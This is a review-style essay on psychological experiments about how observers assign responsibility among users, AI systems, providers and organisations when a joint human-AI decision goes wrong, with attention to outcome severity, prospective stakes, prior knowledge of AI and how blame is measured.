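# How stakes and knowledge affect whom people hold responsible for decisions made by humans and AI together

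## Who can be held responsible for a joint decision, and how experiments measure it

People now make many decisions together with artificial intelligence (AI) systems. For example, a bank officer signs a loan letter after a model scores the applicant, and a judge sets bail after a program estimates the risk that the defendant will reoffend. In these joint decisions, the system usually recommends and the human decides. When the result is bad, other people judge who was responsible, and psychologists call this judgment a responsibility attribution. An attribution is the observer's own view, so it may differ from a court's verdict or a philosopher's conclusion about what each party deserves. Psychologists study attributions through experiments, some of which test whether they change with what was at stake in the decision, or with what the people involved knew about the AI system or the case.

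*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined bank, where an audit finds that a loan officer and an AI model, working as a team, have been turning away qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer says she followed the workflow, and the vendor says its model only made recommendations. The bank's compliance unit cannot find any single action that caused the harm. At least four parties might have to answer for the rejections: the officer, who is the decision-maker; the model; the vendor, or provider, that supplied it; and the bank that used it.

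*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (2026) describes a lawsuit that families of deceased patients brought in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm called nH Predict. The families allege that the company used the algorithm to refuse care that physicians had approved, and that it knew of a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The two sides disagree partly about who made the decisions in practice. Even if they agreed on all the facts, they could still disagree about who was responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings and a party can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

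### The senses of responsibility

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four senses of responsibility. Causal responsibility is the broadest. A party has it if it was a cause of the outcome, even if it was not the only or main cause. Under a test from legal theory, a party was a cause if some set of conditions was sufficient for the outcome with the party's contribution but not without it. The model's score, the officer's signature and the vendor's decision to sell the model for this purpose can all meet this test.

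Role-responsibility is forward-looking and consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position. The officer has a duty to check her files whether or not anything goes wrong. Liability is exposure to legal sanction. Moral responsibility covers both being the author of an act and being open to moral sanction for it, such as blame. Someone can be liable without being morally responsible. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence though nobody thinks the employer did wrong.

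Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause an outcome and have tasks, but cannot have duties, legal liability or moral responsibility, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose not to act as it does. A bank or a software company can have all of these.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, found that ordinary observers do not keep to that line. They used vignette experiments, in which participants judge short cases whose details the researchers vary at random. The cases involved real defendants from Broward County, Florida, where courts had used a risk-scoring program called COMPAS. In the first experiment, each participant read eight cases. An AI program advised the judge on bail in four of them, and a second human judge did so in the other four. Participants then rated their agreement with a series of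 statements about the adviser, from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Each statement was written to capture one sense of responsibility. The second experiment had the same form, except that the AI program or the human judge made the bail decision alone. About 200 people took part in each experiment.

The table gives the average difference between human and AI, in points on that scale. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Half of the participants saw statements about preventing further offences, which are paraphrased here, and the other half saw parallel statements about protecting the defendant's rights.

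| Sense | Statement about the human or AI | Human minus AI, as advisers | Human minus AI, as decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | has the authority to prevent further offences | 0.75* | 0.89* |
| Power | has the skills to prevent them | 0.65* | 0.80* |
| Task | has the task of preventing them | 0.33* | 0.28* |
| Obligation | should ensure that none occur | 0.28* | 0.21* |
| Cause | made a decision that led to the new offence | 0.12 | 0.09 |
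| Blame | deserves blame for failing to prevent it | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Liability | should compensate those harmed | 0.12 | −0.05 |

Participants rated humans higher than AI programs on everything to do with the job and the fitness to do it. They rated the two alike on everything to do with the harm afterwards, even the duty to pay compensation, which a program with no assets could never pay. Human decision-makers received more praise than AI ones, but human advisers received no more than AI advisers. Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify what it had done, and they expected this of AI programs nearly as much as of people.

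However, the equal blame ratings reflect a similar reluctance to blame humans and programs, since blame and liability drew the least agreement of any of the senses of responsibility. In the adviser experiment, participants rated only the adviser, not the judge who followed the advice. Lima and colleagues compared an AI with a human in the same role, so their results cannot show how observers divide responsibility between a human and an AI system that worked on the same case.

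### What a party should and could have prevented

The path model, a general theory of blame that the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed in 2014, offers one explanation of why people might blame a program whose authority and skill they doubt. In the model, an observer who sees that a norm has been violated first judges whether a given party caused the violation. If not, the observer assigns that party little or no blame and stops. If so, the observer judges whether the party acted intentionally. If the harm was intentional, the observer considers the party's reasons. If it was unintentional, as is usual when an AI system errs, the observer judges whether the party *should* have prevented the outcome (obligation) and whether it *could* have (capacity). The loan officer had an obligation to treat applicants fairly. Whether she had the capacity depends on whether she could see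 why the model rejected people, and whether the bank gave her the time and power to overrule it.

Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, found signs of this reasoning in a case involving AI. In their second experiment, 501 people sorted photographs of mushrooms with the help of an AI app. They then imagined that a friend fell ill after eating a mushroom they had provided and the app had classed as edible. On separate seven-point scales, they blamed themselves (4.74) and the AI system (4.63) most, the developers somewhat less (4.27), and the friend least (3.70). Their written reasons dealt mostly with obligation and capacity. One participant wrote that they could have shown the mushroom to an expert, and another that developers must check their app. Some considered only causation and assigned about the same blame to everyone who had contributed.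 Participants who thought they could have spotted the error also blamed themselves more, but the correlation was weak (0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match) and does not establish that the belief caused the blame.

The bail results fit the early part of this account better than the end of it. Lima and colleagues point out that participants saw humans and AI programs as equally causal and blamed them equally, as one would expect if people must see an agent as a cause before they blame it. But participants also gave the programs less obligation and much less skill, so the programs should have received less blame if those two judgements determined its amount. Perhaps blame was too low overall for a gap to appear, or perhaps observers apply the full sequence to people and a shorter one to machines. The bail data are consistent with both explanations, and the obligation-and-capacity account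 is a safer guide to judgements of the human than of the AI.

On this account, if the parties could see before acting that much could be lost, observers may demand more care from the human, which raises her obligation and makes a lapse attract more blame. Harm that nobody could have foreseen, however severe, changes neither what the officer should have done nor what she could have done, so on a strict reading it should not change her blame. Knowledge mainly affects capacity, apart from the old philosophical point that people must understand what they are doing to be responsible at all. An officer who has learned that the model misjudges self-employed applicants can catch an error that an uninformed colleague would miss. Knowledge may also affect obligation, if observers think that anyone who knows of a fault ought to look for it.

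People can blame one party more without blaming another less. Higher stakes may oblige the officer to read the file twice and the provider to test the model more thoroughly. If so, observers will judge both more harshly when the model fails. Whether a researcher can detect this depends on how the questionnaire is designed.

### Independent ratings and fixed-sum allocations

Researchers collect attributions of responsibility in two main ways. With independent ratings, participants score each party on its own scale, so all the scores can rise together. With a fixed-sum allocation, participants divide 100% among the parties, so one share can grow only if another shrinks.

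In a hypothetical experiment, one group of observers reads about a lending error and rates how responsible three parties are, from 0 to 100. A second group reads about a more serious version of the same error.

| Party | Rating, first case | Rating, graver case | Share, first case | Share, graver case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the loan officer) | 60 | 72 | 40% | 40% |
| AI system | 30 | 36 | 20% | 20% |
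| Provider | 60 | 72 | 40% | 40% |
| Total | 150 | 180 | 100% | 100% |

A party's share is its rating divided by the total of all the ratings. Here every rating has gone up by a fifth, so the total has too, and the shares stay the same. A researcher using independent ratings would correctly report that participants hold everyone more responsible in graver cases. If the participants' percentages followed their ratings, a researcher using a fixed sum would also be correct to report no effect. A party's share can also change when its rating doesn't. If the bank is added to the first case with a rating of 50, the officer's share drops from 40% to 30%, although her rating is the same.

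*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) used two measures of blame to test whether people who see a mind in an AI system blame the system more and the humans behind it less. In one experiment, 163 participants read that an AI had ranked people of high status first for vaccines, or had censored important news. Some read a version in which the AI had a name, an age and hobbies. On separate seven-point scales, this humanising description raised the AI's fault from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's fault went from 5.63 to 6.04, a rise that could easily be chance. In another experiment, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child, and divided 100% of the fault among five parties. With the humanising description, the AI's share rose from 5.8% to 10.2% and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

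The fixed sum may have produced the fall in the company's share, but this is not certain, because the two experiments also used different stories. The fall passed the usual statistical threshold only narrowly (p = .045), and only on a one-tailed test, which counts a change in one direction alone. Joo had not predicted which party would benefit, and compared several. Converting the average ratings from the first of these experiments into shares moves the company only from 30.0% to 29.6%, so the conversion alone does not explain the difference between the results. Participants may judge differently when they have to trade one party off against another, and Joo suggests that the constraint led them to consider the AI's role more distinctly. Joo advises interpreting the findings with caution because they were so sensitive to the measure.

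The two formats also produce different correlations between judgements of the parties. In Joo's first survey, participants divided 100% among an AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and every pair of shares was negatively correlated. Some negative correlation is unavoidable when shares must add up to a fixed sum. In the mushroom experiment, where each party had its own scale, blame for the AI system was unrelated to blame for oneself (a correlation of 0.01) but rose strongly with blame for the developers (0.63). It seems that people who blame the app often blame its developers too.

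Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, gave university students scenarios about failures of automation and asked them to rate the responsibility of operators, developers and the AI. The ratings added up to more than 100%. They infer that the students' judgements were not wholly rational, but that follows only if responsibility is a fixed quantity, and in most of the senses above it is not. Two parties can each be a necessary part of what caused a harm, and each can have neglected a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented the harm by itself. Compensation is the clearest exception, because the victim's loss is a definite sum to be divided among those who pay. A total above 100% is therefore not an error in a study of blame, and an experimenter who rules out such totals in advance cannot discover whether higher stakes raise blame for every party.

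Fixed-sum allocations are useful when the practical question is comparative, as when an inquiry must decide whom to pursue first. But the shares depend on which parties are listed. In Joo's opening survey, which listed four parties, programmers received 40% on average. In the later experiment, Joo added the team that managed the AI, and programmers received 23% without the humanising description. The stories also differed, but a longer list would tend to shrink the programmers' share anyway.

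### How the AI system's part changes the verdict on the human

Even apart from stakes and knowledge, the presence of an AI system changes how observers see the person using it. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, studied a system with about as little independence as an AI can have. In their scenario, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. An AI assistant can warn the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The assistant is either on or off, and the cars either collide or do not. The 746 participants rated the driver and the assistant on separate scales from −100 to 100.

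When the cars collided, the driver's responsibility rating was 28 points lower with the assistant on than with it off, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The two were rated on independent scales, so a higher rating for the assistant did not automatically lower the driver's. The driver was still rated 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided the collision, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points to about the driver's level, so participants gave it more credit for a good outcome than responsibility for a bad one. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. Participants still described the assistant as a tool, which is odd because people do not usually hold tools responsible for anything.

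Longin and colleagues then repeated the collision story with 194 new participants and a warning device without AI. Switching this device on did not raise its responsibility rating; if anything, the rating fell slightly. They conclude that responsibility spreads to a warning system only when it contains AI. The ratings of the device clearly fit this conclusion, but the ratings of the driver are less clear. The driver's rating was 17 points lower with the ordinary device on, compared with 28 points lower with the AI assistant on. Longin and colleagues did not count the 17-point fall as statistically reliable, but the difference between the two falls is not large, and they come from separate samples. Some of the reduction in the driver's responsibility with an AI assistant may therefore come from having any warning system.

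Judgments of responsibility also change as the AI takes on more of the task. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the AI to be the greater cause of an outcome when it had chosen the means, or both the means and the goal, and the human to be the greater cause when the human had set both. Yet when the experimenters swapped the two roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more causal than the AI for the same action. They also rated the developer as highly causal, despite the developer's distance from the outcome in the causal chain, and this lowered the human user's causal rating.

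*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* (Liu and Li, 2026) measures how responsibility ratings change as an AI does more of the work. Each of the 300 participants read one of three versions of a legal case in which the recommendation gave too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it drafted a recommendation that the human reviewer could inspect, revise or reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. On seven-point scales, the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. The AI's rating rose by 2.77 points overall and the reviewer's fell by only 1.69, a difference that a fixed-sum measure could not have shown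 because it forces the two changes to be equal.

The cause of the fall is unclear because, as Liu and Li state, the three versions differed in what the AI did, how much authority the reviewer had, and how much chance there was to step in. On the obligation-and-capacity account, the last two differences might explain most of the fall. A reviewer who can only check the procedure could hardly have noticed the neglected evidence, however capable the software. The responsibility score also averages items on legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent error, and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. Lima and colleagues' results give good reason to keep these separate.

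The result also depends on the comparison. Liu and Li compared a larger role for the AI with a smaller one. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one and found that the AI teammate raises the human's responsibility. An experiment on stakes or knowledge therefore has to keep the human's role in the decision constant. If the reviewer in the high-stakes story also has less power to overrule the AI, a drop in blame may come from that difference rather than from the stakes.

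## Whether higher stakes change who is held responsible

An experimenter who raises the stakes of a decision can be changing the outcome severity, which is how bad the result turned out to be, or the prospective stakes, which are how much there seemed to be to gain or lose before anyone decided. Suppose that a hospital pharmacist twice approves an AI system's recommendation of penicillin without checking the patient's file for allergies. The first patient has no allergy and recovers, but the second is allergic and dies. The pharmacist was equally careless both times and ran the same risk, so the prospective stakes were the same. Only the severity of the outcome differed, because of luck.

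Now suppose that on Wednesday she approves a vitamin tablet just as carelessly, and nothing goes wrong. The outcome is the same as on Monday, but the prospective stakes differ because she risked a life on Monday and very little on Wednesday.

The obligation-and-capacity account of blame implies that blame should depend on risk but not on luck. Someone who blames the pharmacist more for Tuesday than for Monday has either blamed her for bad luck or decided, knowing of the death, that she should have foreseen it.

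Experiments tend to blur the stakes of a decision with its outcome. Unless both versions of a story state the risk, changing the outcome also changes how risky the decision looks, because people who read about a death learn that a death was possible, while people who read about a harmless mistake may never consider it. Tsumura and Yamada (2025) varied topic importance, which differs from both stakes and outcome because a subject can matter greatly to someone even when little depends on the decision.

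### Luck and blame in ordinary accidents

Observers let luck affect their judgments. In 2016 Martin and Cushman gave online participants a story about a woman, Cynthia, who drives through a pile of leaves and feels two bumps. In one version, two children were hiding in the leaves, and both died. Of the participants who read it, 94% wanted Cynthia punished, and their average sentence was one to three years in prison. In the other version, Cynthia did and knew the same things, but the bumps were large sticks, and 85% of participants assigned no punishment.

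Psychologists have studied this effect since 1966, when Elaine Walster asked students to judge the owner of a parked car that had rolled down a hill. The students held him more responsible when the consequences were worse. Walster's explanation, which became known as defensive attribution, was that people find a terrible accident less frightening if someone was at fault, because then they could avoid a similar one by being careful. In 1970, Kelly Shaver proposed a different defensive motive, that observers who can imagine causing such an accident would not want to be blamed for it and so should be more lenient toward the person who caused it. The two explanations therefore make opposite predictions about observers who identify with the person at fault.

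Later results were mixed. One experiment, in which 200 students heard recorded accounts of an accident, found no overall effect of severity. However, a review of the literature by Robbennolt (2000), cited in *Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (2021), found that people tend to assign more responsibility when an injury is more severe.

The same chapter describes how the effect can distort a trial. In a civil case, the severity of an injury should help determine how much the defendant pays, but not whether the defendant is liable. Mock jurors used it to decide both. In another mock trial, based on a real crash, a truck driver lost control in a construction zone and injured an oncoming motorist. The driver's conduct strongly affected the jurors' view of his liability, while the severity of the injuries had a smaller effect.

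Sympathy for the victim, as well as fear of the same fate, may lead people to assign more responsibility when the harm is severe. Bornstein (1998), in *From Compassion to Compensation*, found that badly hurt plaintiffs won more often even though the evidence of liability was the same. Severity affected the verdict only to the extent that it made participants feel more warmly towards the plaintiff. Hindsight probably contributes too. People who know that something ended badly tend to overestimate how likely it was beforehand, and ignoring a likely disaster seems more negligent than ignoring a remote one.

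In a joint decision, sympathy for a dead patient could raise blame for everyone involved, including the AI system. Hindsight should mainly affect blame for the parties whom observers expect to look ahead, such as the pharmacist and the provider. Defensive motives should affect blame for the pharmacist most, since observers can imagine having her job but not being a piece of software. Severity might therefore change the division of responsibility considerably or not at all, depending on which of these explanations is right.

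The wording of the question may also matter. *To Blame is Human*, a quantitative review of severity and blame in large-scale crises, lists the term used, such as "blame" or "responsibility", among the factors that might change how the two are related.

### Severity when an AI system is at fault

Hong, Wang and Lanz (2020) tested how the severity of harm affects blame for human and AI drivers. Their 284 participants read about a driver who was either a human or an AI and whose victim either survived or died. Participants blamed the driver more when the victim died, and they blamed AI drivers more than human ones. The driver's gender, which the study also varied, made no significant difference.

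Hong and colleagues attribute the extra blame for the AI to its dissimilarity from the people judging it. That fits Shaver's version of defensive attribution, since people don't need to protect themselves by being lenient to a machine. But each story had only one driver to judge, so the ratings could not show how people divide responsibility. The separate effects of severity and the kind of driver also do not establish that a death widens the gap in blame between AI and human drivers.

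Two experiments about a factory robot included more parties. Participants rated how much blame the robot, the company and the developers each deserved, on separate scales. In the first experiment, 276 participants read that a robot named George had killed Lucy, a maintenance worker, by crushing her head. In one version George did it on purpose, having learned that he could work faster without her. In another he malfunctioned, and in a third the story gave no reason. The second experiment had 186 new participants and used only the intentional and malfunction versions, and George cut Lucy's fingers instead of killing her.

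When Lucy died, participants blamed the company and the developers about as much if George had malfunctioned as if he had acted on purpose. When she had a minor injury, they blamed both more if he had acted on purpose. The researchers suggested that a death leads people to blame the humans behind a machine even for an accident. Participants' ratings of how wrong the robot's action was, on a seven-point scale, are compatible with this. The deliberate act scored 6.75 when Lucy died and 6.25 when she had a minor injury, while the accident scored 6.10 and 3.77 respectively. Severity apparently changed judgments of the accident a lot but had little effect on judgments of the deliberate act, which people condemned in either case.

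These comparisons are suggestive at best, because severity varied only between experiments, which used separate samples. An effect of intention that appears in one sample but not in another is weak evidence that the two effects differ. The minor injuries also differed. Lucy needed stitches and a few days off after the deliberate cut but was back at work the next day after the accidental one, and participants rated the deliberate injury as more severe (3.15 against 2.59). In both experiments, though, the developers received the most blame, then the company, then the robot, so any shift in responsibility due to severity was too small to change that order. No human decision-maker took part in the robot's action, so the experiments provide no evidence about someone in the pharmacist's position.

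*Blame games* (2025) reports an experiment that did test every combination of the two factors. Its 250 participants read about an error of low or high severity, made by a human or an AI. Human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors at both levels of severity. The difference was larger among participants who thought AI less capable than humans of having feelings and consciousness. Despite the title, the researchers measured emotion, which can differ from judgments of responsibility. A patient may be furious with a careless doctor and merely exasperated by faulty software, yet hold each responsible for the harm it caused. This could explain why people felt more strongly about human errors here but blamed AI drivers more in the experiment by Hong and colleagues.

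In *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (2026), Merz and Terrucha separated what a decision-maker intended from what happened. They used the "trembling hand" game, in which one player chooses how to treat another but chance can overturn the choice, so a player who means to be fair may produce an unfair result. The decision-maker was either a human or an AI. In the preliminary results, participants punished mainly according to the outcome. Intentions had only a marginal effect, and only for human decision-makers. When the outcome was unintended, it made no significant difference whether a human or an AI had decided.

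If the final results agree, luck counts against an AI much as it counts against a person. However, the game compares a fair outcome with an unfair one, not a bad outcome with a worse one. That difference could matter, because participants in the experiment by Longin and colleagues gave the AI driving assistant far more credit for avoiding a collision than responsibility for having one, while their rating of the driver barely changed. People may follow one rule for credit and another for blame, and an experiment that compares success with failure will mix the two. Isolating the effect of severity requires comparing two failures, one worse than the other.

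### A severe and a mild failure in the same kind of team

Nyilasy and colleagues compared two failures of human–AI teams in the second of their four studies. All four, with 1,801 participants in total, concern a team of two processing a bank's loan applications. One member is always human, and the other is either an AI system or a second human. An investigation finds the team at fault, but the story gives no clue about which member made the mistake. Participants divide responsibility between the two using sliders from 0 to 100, where a higher score means more responsibility for the human. Depending on the version, participants either imagine being that human or judge an employee.

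| Study | What the team did wrong | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminated between applicants | Participant's own | 47.81 | 40.81 | 7.00 |
| 2 (602 people), high harm | Falsified clients' financial information | An employee's | 64.59 | 51.42 | 13.17 |
| 2, low harm | Put wrong file numbers on applications | An employee's | 64.96 | 53.83 | 11.13 |
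| 3 (296 people) | Lent more than applicants could repay | Participant's own | 58.85 | 48.49 | 10.36 |
| 4 (601 people), self | Discriminated between applicants | Participant's own | 55.64 | 45.30 | 10.34 |
| 4, other | Discriminated between applicants | An employee's | 64.10 | 55.08 | 9.02 |

In every case, people held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Nyilasy and colleagues call this AI-induced human responsibility. They find it striking that people took more responsibility even when judging themselves, since they could easily have blamed the machine and nothing in the story suggested they had done anything wrong.

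The name slightly overstates what a slider measures, which is only how observers split responsibility between the employee and the teammate. Suppose that observers, asked about each party separately, would rate both the employee and a human colleague 60 out of 100. The employee's share is then 50%. If the colleague is replaced with an AI system that they would rate only 33, the employee's share rises to about 65%, close to the scores in Study 2, although the employee's own rating is still 60. The results may mean that people hold the human more responsible when the teammate is an AI, or that they hold an AI teammate less responsible than a human colleague. The sliders cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

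Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, the degree to which each member of the team seems free to choose. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In Study 2, participants used further sliders to rate the two teammates' autonomy. The human scored about 70 with an AI teammate and about 53 with a human one. In a statistical model, autonomy accounted for less than half of the overall effect (5.33 of 12.15 points). In Studies 3 and 4, the researchers found no sign that the effect came from a threat to people's self-worth or from doubts about whether the AI had a mind.

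The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, and the researchers never varied autonomy directly. Participants who had just assigned most of the responsibility to the employee might well have rated the employee as more autonomous for that reason.

Study 2 varied how much harm the team caused. In the high-harm version, the team had falsified clients' financial information and lent them more than they could afford. In the low-harm version, it had put the wrong file numbers on applications, and another team had to work overtime to correct them. The AI teammate raised the human's score by about 13 points in the high-harm version and 11 in the low-harm version. Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether this difference of about 2 points was an interaction, meaning that the AI teammate's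 effect depends on the level of harm, and found it was far from significant (p = .502).

The paper's summary table gives 65.59 instead of 64.59 for the high-harm case, which would make the AI effect 14.17 points and the gap about 3, but would not change the conclusion. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because it matches the published test of the interaction and makes the average of the two effects 12.15, the overall effect the paper reports.

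Severity may still affect how responsibility is divided, even though the result was not significant. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about −4 to 8 points, and a true gap of 8 would be considerable next to an AI effect of about 12 points. Nyilasy and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a small-to-moderate difference between two groups, but detecting a difference between two such differences with the same confidence requires a much larger sample.

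When a human and an AI made the decision together, the split of responsibility between them hardly changed with the stakes. The human scored 64.59 when the harm was serious and 64.96 when it was minor. Most of the gap comes from the teams of two humans, where the employee scored 51.42 in one version and 53.83 in the other. That difference is probably noise, because the two employees were interchangeable and observers had no reason to favour either.

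This may be because people divide responsibility according to who seemed free to choose, and a worse result does not make the AI any more independent. The autonomy ratings support this explanation, since the level of harm made no significant difference to them either (p = .779).

However, the two versions differ in the kind of wrongdoing as well as the amount of harm. Falsifying a client's finances sounds dishonest and harms the bank's clients, while mixing up file numbers sounds clumsy and inconveniences colleagues. Observers may think that a person is more likely to have lied and a computer more likely to have mislabelled a file, or the reverse, and either belief could have hidden or imitated an effect of severity. The manipulation check does not rule this out, because participants only had to identify which of the two things had happened. More than 90% did so correctly, which shows that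 they remembered the story but not how much worse they thought one version was. A cleaner test would keep the same error, such as a misread payslip, and change only how much it harmed the client.

Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. This matters little for the main effect, which appeared in all four studies, but more for the comparison of harm levels, which appears in only one. The researchers have made their data and code available, so others can at least check the analysis.

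### What people could see was at stake

Researchers studying prospective stakes have mostly asked whether people are willing to use an algorithm at all, rather than whom they hold responsible. In 2023 Filiz, Judek and colleagues, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, reported an experiment that began from the expectation that people choose more carefully when more is at stake, and so pick whichever option works best. Each of 143 students at a German university played a businessperson who offers customers a service and must assign it to an algorithm or to human experts. They all knew that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A success earned the student €4, so choosing the experts meant accepting a lower chance of being paid.

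Only the service varied. A failure in driving passengers, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files could do serious harm, while a failure in matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather would only be unpleasant. The students chose the algorithm less often for the serious services (51%) than for the others (71%). Filiz and colleagues call this a tragedy because people avoided the better option most when a mistake would do the most damage.

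But the services differ in more than gravity. People are more used to automated weather forecasts than to automated drivers, and a criminal case raises moral questions that a recipe does not. Filiz and colleagues tried all ten ways of sorting the six services into two groups of three, and only sorting by gravity produced a significant difference. Sorting by how mature the technology was came close, though (p = .056), and it is hard to separate such factors with only six services. The students' own ratings of gravity also divide the services less sharply than the two groups suggest. They rated choosing recipes at 7.87 out of 10, not far below criminal case files at 8.68.

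In *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) removed this problem by using a single decision. They asked 150 students to choose, on behalf of a large company, between the advice of a management consultant and that of a computer program, with success rates again of 60% and 70%. Half of the students read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and the other half read that a failure could threaten the company's existence. Everyone received the same €1 for a success, so the stakes differed only for the imaginary company.

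The table shows how many students preferred the consultant. The first two rows come from the paper, and the last row is the difference between them.

| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 13 of 75 (17%) | 23 of 75 (31%) |
| Business students | 6 of 52 (12%) | 17 of 47 (36%) |
| Other students | 7 of 23 (30%) | 6 of 28 (21%) |

The overall difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = .056). It is clear among the business students (p = .008), whom Filiz and colleagues describe as perhaps more familiar with this kind of decision. Among the other students the difference is reversed, but only 13 of them chose the consultant, so this could easily be chance. The experiment offers some support, all of it from the business students, for the idea that people turn to humans when a decision is serious.

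Other evidence is also divided. Filiz and colleagues (2023) mention a survey in which people were less willing to rely on algorithms to diagnose disease or select job applicants than to check spelling or plan a route. They also mention an experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, who varied how much an algorithm's error would hurt the person affected, for example by wrongly denying them a loan. The severity of the harm did not affect how strongly participants demanded that someone improve the algorithm.

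None of this work examined who would be responsible. A manager may prefer a consultant for a grave decision because she wants someone who can answer for a failure. She may also distrust the program, whatever its success rate, or believe that such an important decision deserves human attention. Only the first reason concerns responsibility, and her choice alone does not show which reason she had.

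It is also not known whether people who make decisions with AI feel more responsible as the consequences grow. Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to judge themselves in Studies 1, 3 and 4, but the harm in those studies was always serious. When they varied the harm, they asked participants to judge someone else.

Higher stakes could lead people to blame a hospital either for using an AI system or for refusing to use one. If most people think humans should make grave decisions, they might blame a hospital for letting an AI system choose between treatments for a dangerous illness, even if the system outperforms doctors. But a hospital that insisted on a doctor with a worse record would be accepting more deaths, and a well-informed observer might blame it for that. An experimenter could test how stakes affect blame by describing the same error with the same mild result and varying only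 how much harm had been possible. In the pharmacist example, the patient would be unharmed in every version, and participants would learn in advance whether the drug the pharmacist failed to check was penicillin or a vitamin.

### Raising responsibility and moving it

The claim that severity raises responsibility overall is separate from the claim that it shifts responsibility between the human and the AI. The older experiments on accidents, together with Hong and colleagues' results on drivers, support the first claim but have little bearing on the second, because they mostly concern one party judged alone. Study 2 by Nyilasy and colleagues addresses the second claim and suggests that the division stays about the same. It cannot test the first because its sliders fix the total. The two results are compatible, since both parties' ratings can rise while their shares stay the same.

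Even with separate ratings, whether severity shifts responsibility from one party to the other can depend on whether responsibility is measured in points or as a share of the total, so any answer has to specify the measure. Suppose that observers rate the officer 40 and the AI system 20 for a minor error, and that a serious error adds 20 points to each. The officer is still 20 points ahead, but her share of the total drops from 67% to 60%, because the same addition makes a bigger proportional difference to the party that started lower. From these ratings, one researcher could correctly report that severity raised responsibility equally for both, and another that it moved responsibility towards the AI.

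Recent studies of joint decisions have not collected the ratings needed to settle this. Liu and Li, for example, scored the human reviewer and the AI separately, as the question requires, but all three of their stories ended in the same inappropriate outcome. An experiment with their separate scales and two levels of harm from the same error would test both claims. It could also include the provider and the organisation, which the sliders in the lending studies left out. With ratings for only two teammates, researchers cannot tell whether a death makes observers look beyond the loan officer or the pharmacist to the people who built and bought the system.

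## The experiment that tested knowledge of AI and importance of the topic together

Observers' knowledge and interests, as well as how badly a case ended, may affect how far they look beyond the person who used an AI system when assigning responsibility. People who know how companies build these systems may think of the provider sooner, and people who care about the subject may think about the case for longer. In *Where Responsibility Lies in Human-AI decision making*, Tsumura and Yamada (2025) examined both possibilities in one experiment with 588 participants, asking whom people hold accountable when an AI system or robot assists someone and the assistance fails.

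Prior knowledge of AI and robots was associated with holding both the AI or robot and its developer or provider more responsible. People also held the developer or provider more responsible when the topic was very important to the person concerned.

How important a topic is to someone can differ from how much is at stake. Suppose a keen gardener prunes a rose in the wrong month because an AI app told her to. The topic is very important to her, but the stakes are low because she loses only one summer's flowers. Her brother, who finds pensions boring, might lose thousands of pounds by following an app's advice about his pension. The topic is unimportant to him, but the stakes are high.

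### What the published account leaves out

Tsumura and Yamada published the experiment as a one-paragraph abstract in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, and no fuller account appears to be public. They state that the design had three factors but identify only knowledge and importance. They do not describe the scenarios, give averages or effect sizes, or report anything about the human user. They also do not say whether the effect of knowledge depended on the importance of the topic.

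The missing effect sizes matter because even a small difference can be statistically significant in a sample of 588. Suppose half the participants knew a lot about AI and half knew little, and ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A difference of a quarter of a point between the two groups' averages would pass the usual threshold for significance. In Liu and Li's legal case, the human reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points as the AI took over more of the work. The knowledge effect could be as large as that, or too small to matter to a court or a company.

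It is harder to tell why no result is reported for the user. Knowledge may have made no difference to the user's responsibility, or it may have made a difference that was left out to fit the results into a single paragraph. Without that result, nobody can tell whether informed participants excused the user or held everyone more responsible.

### Whose knowledge, and where it came from

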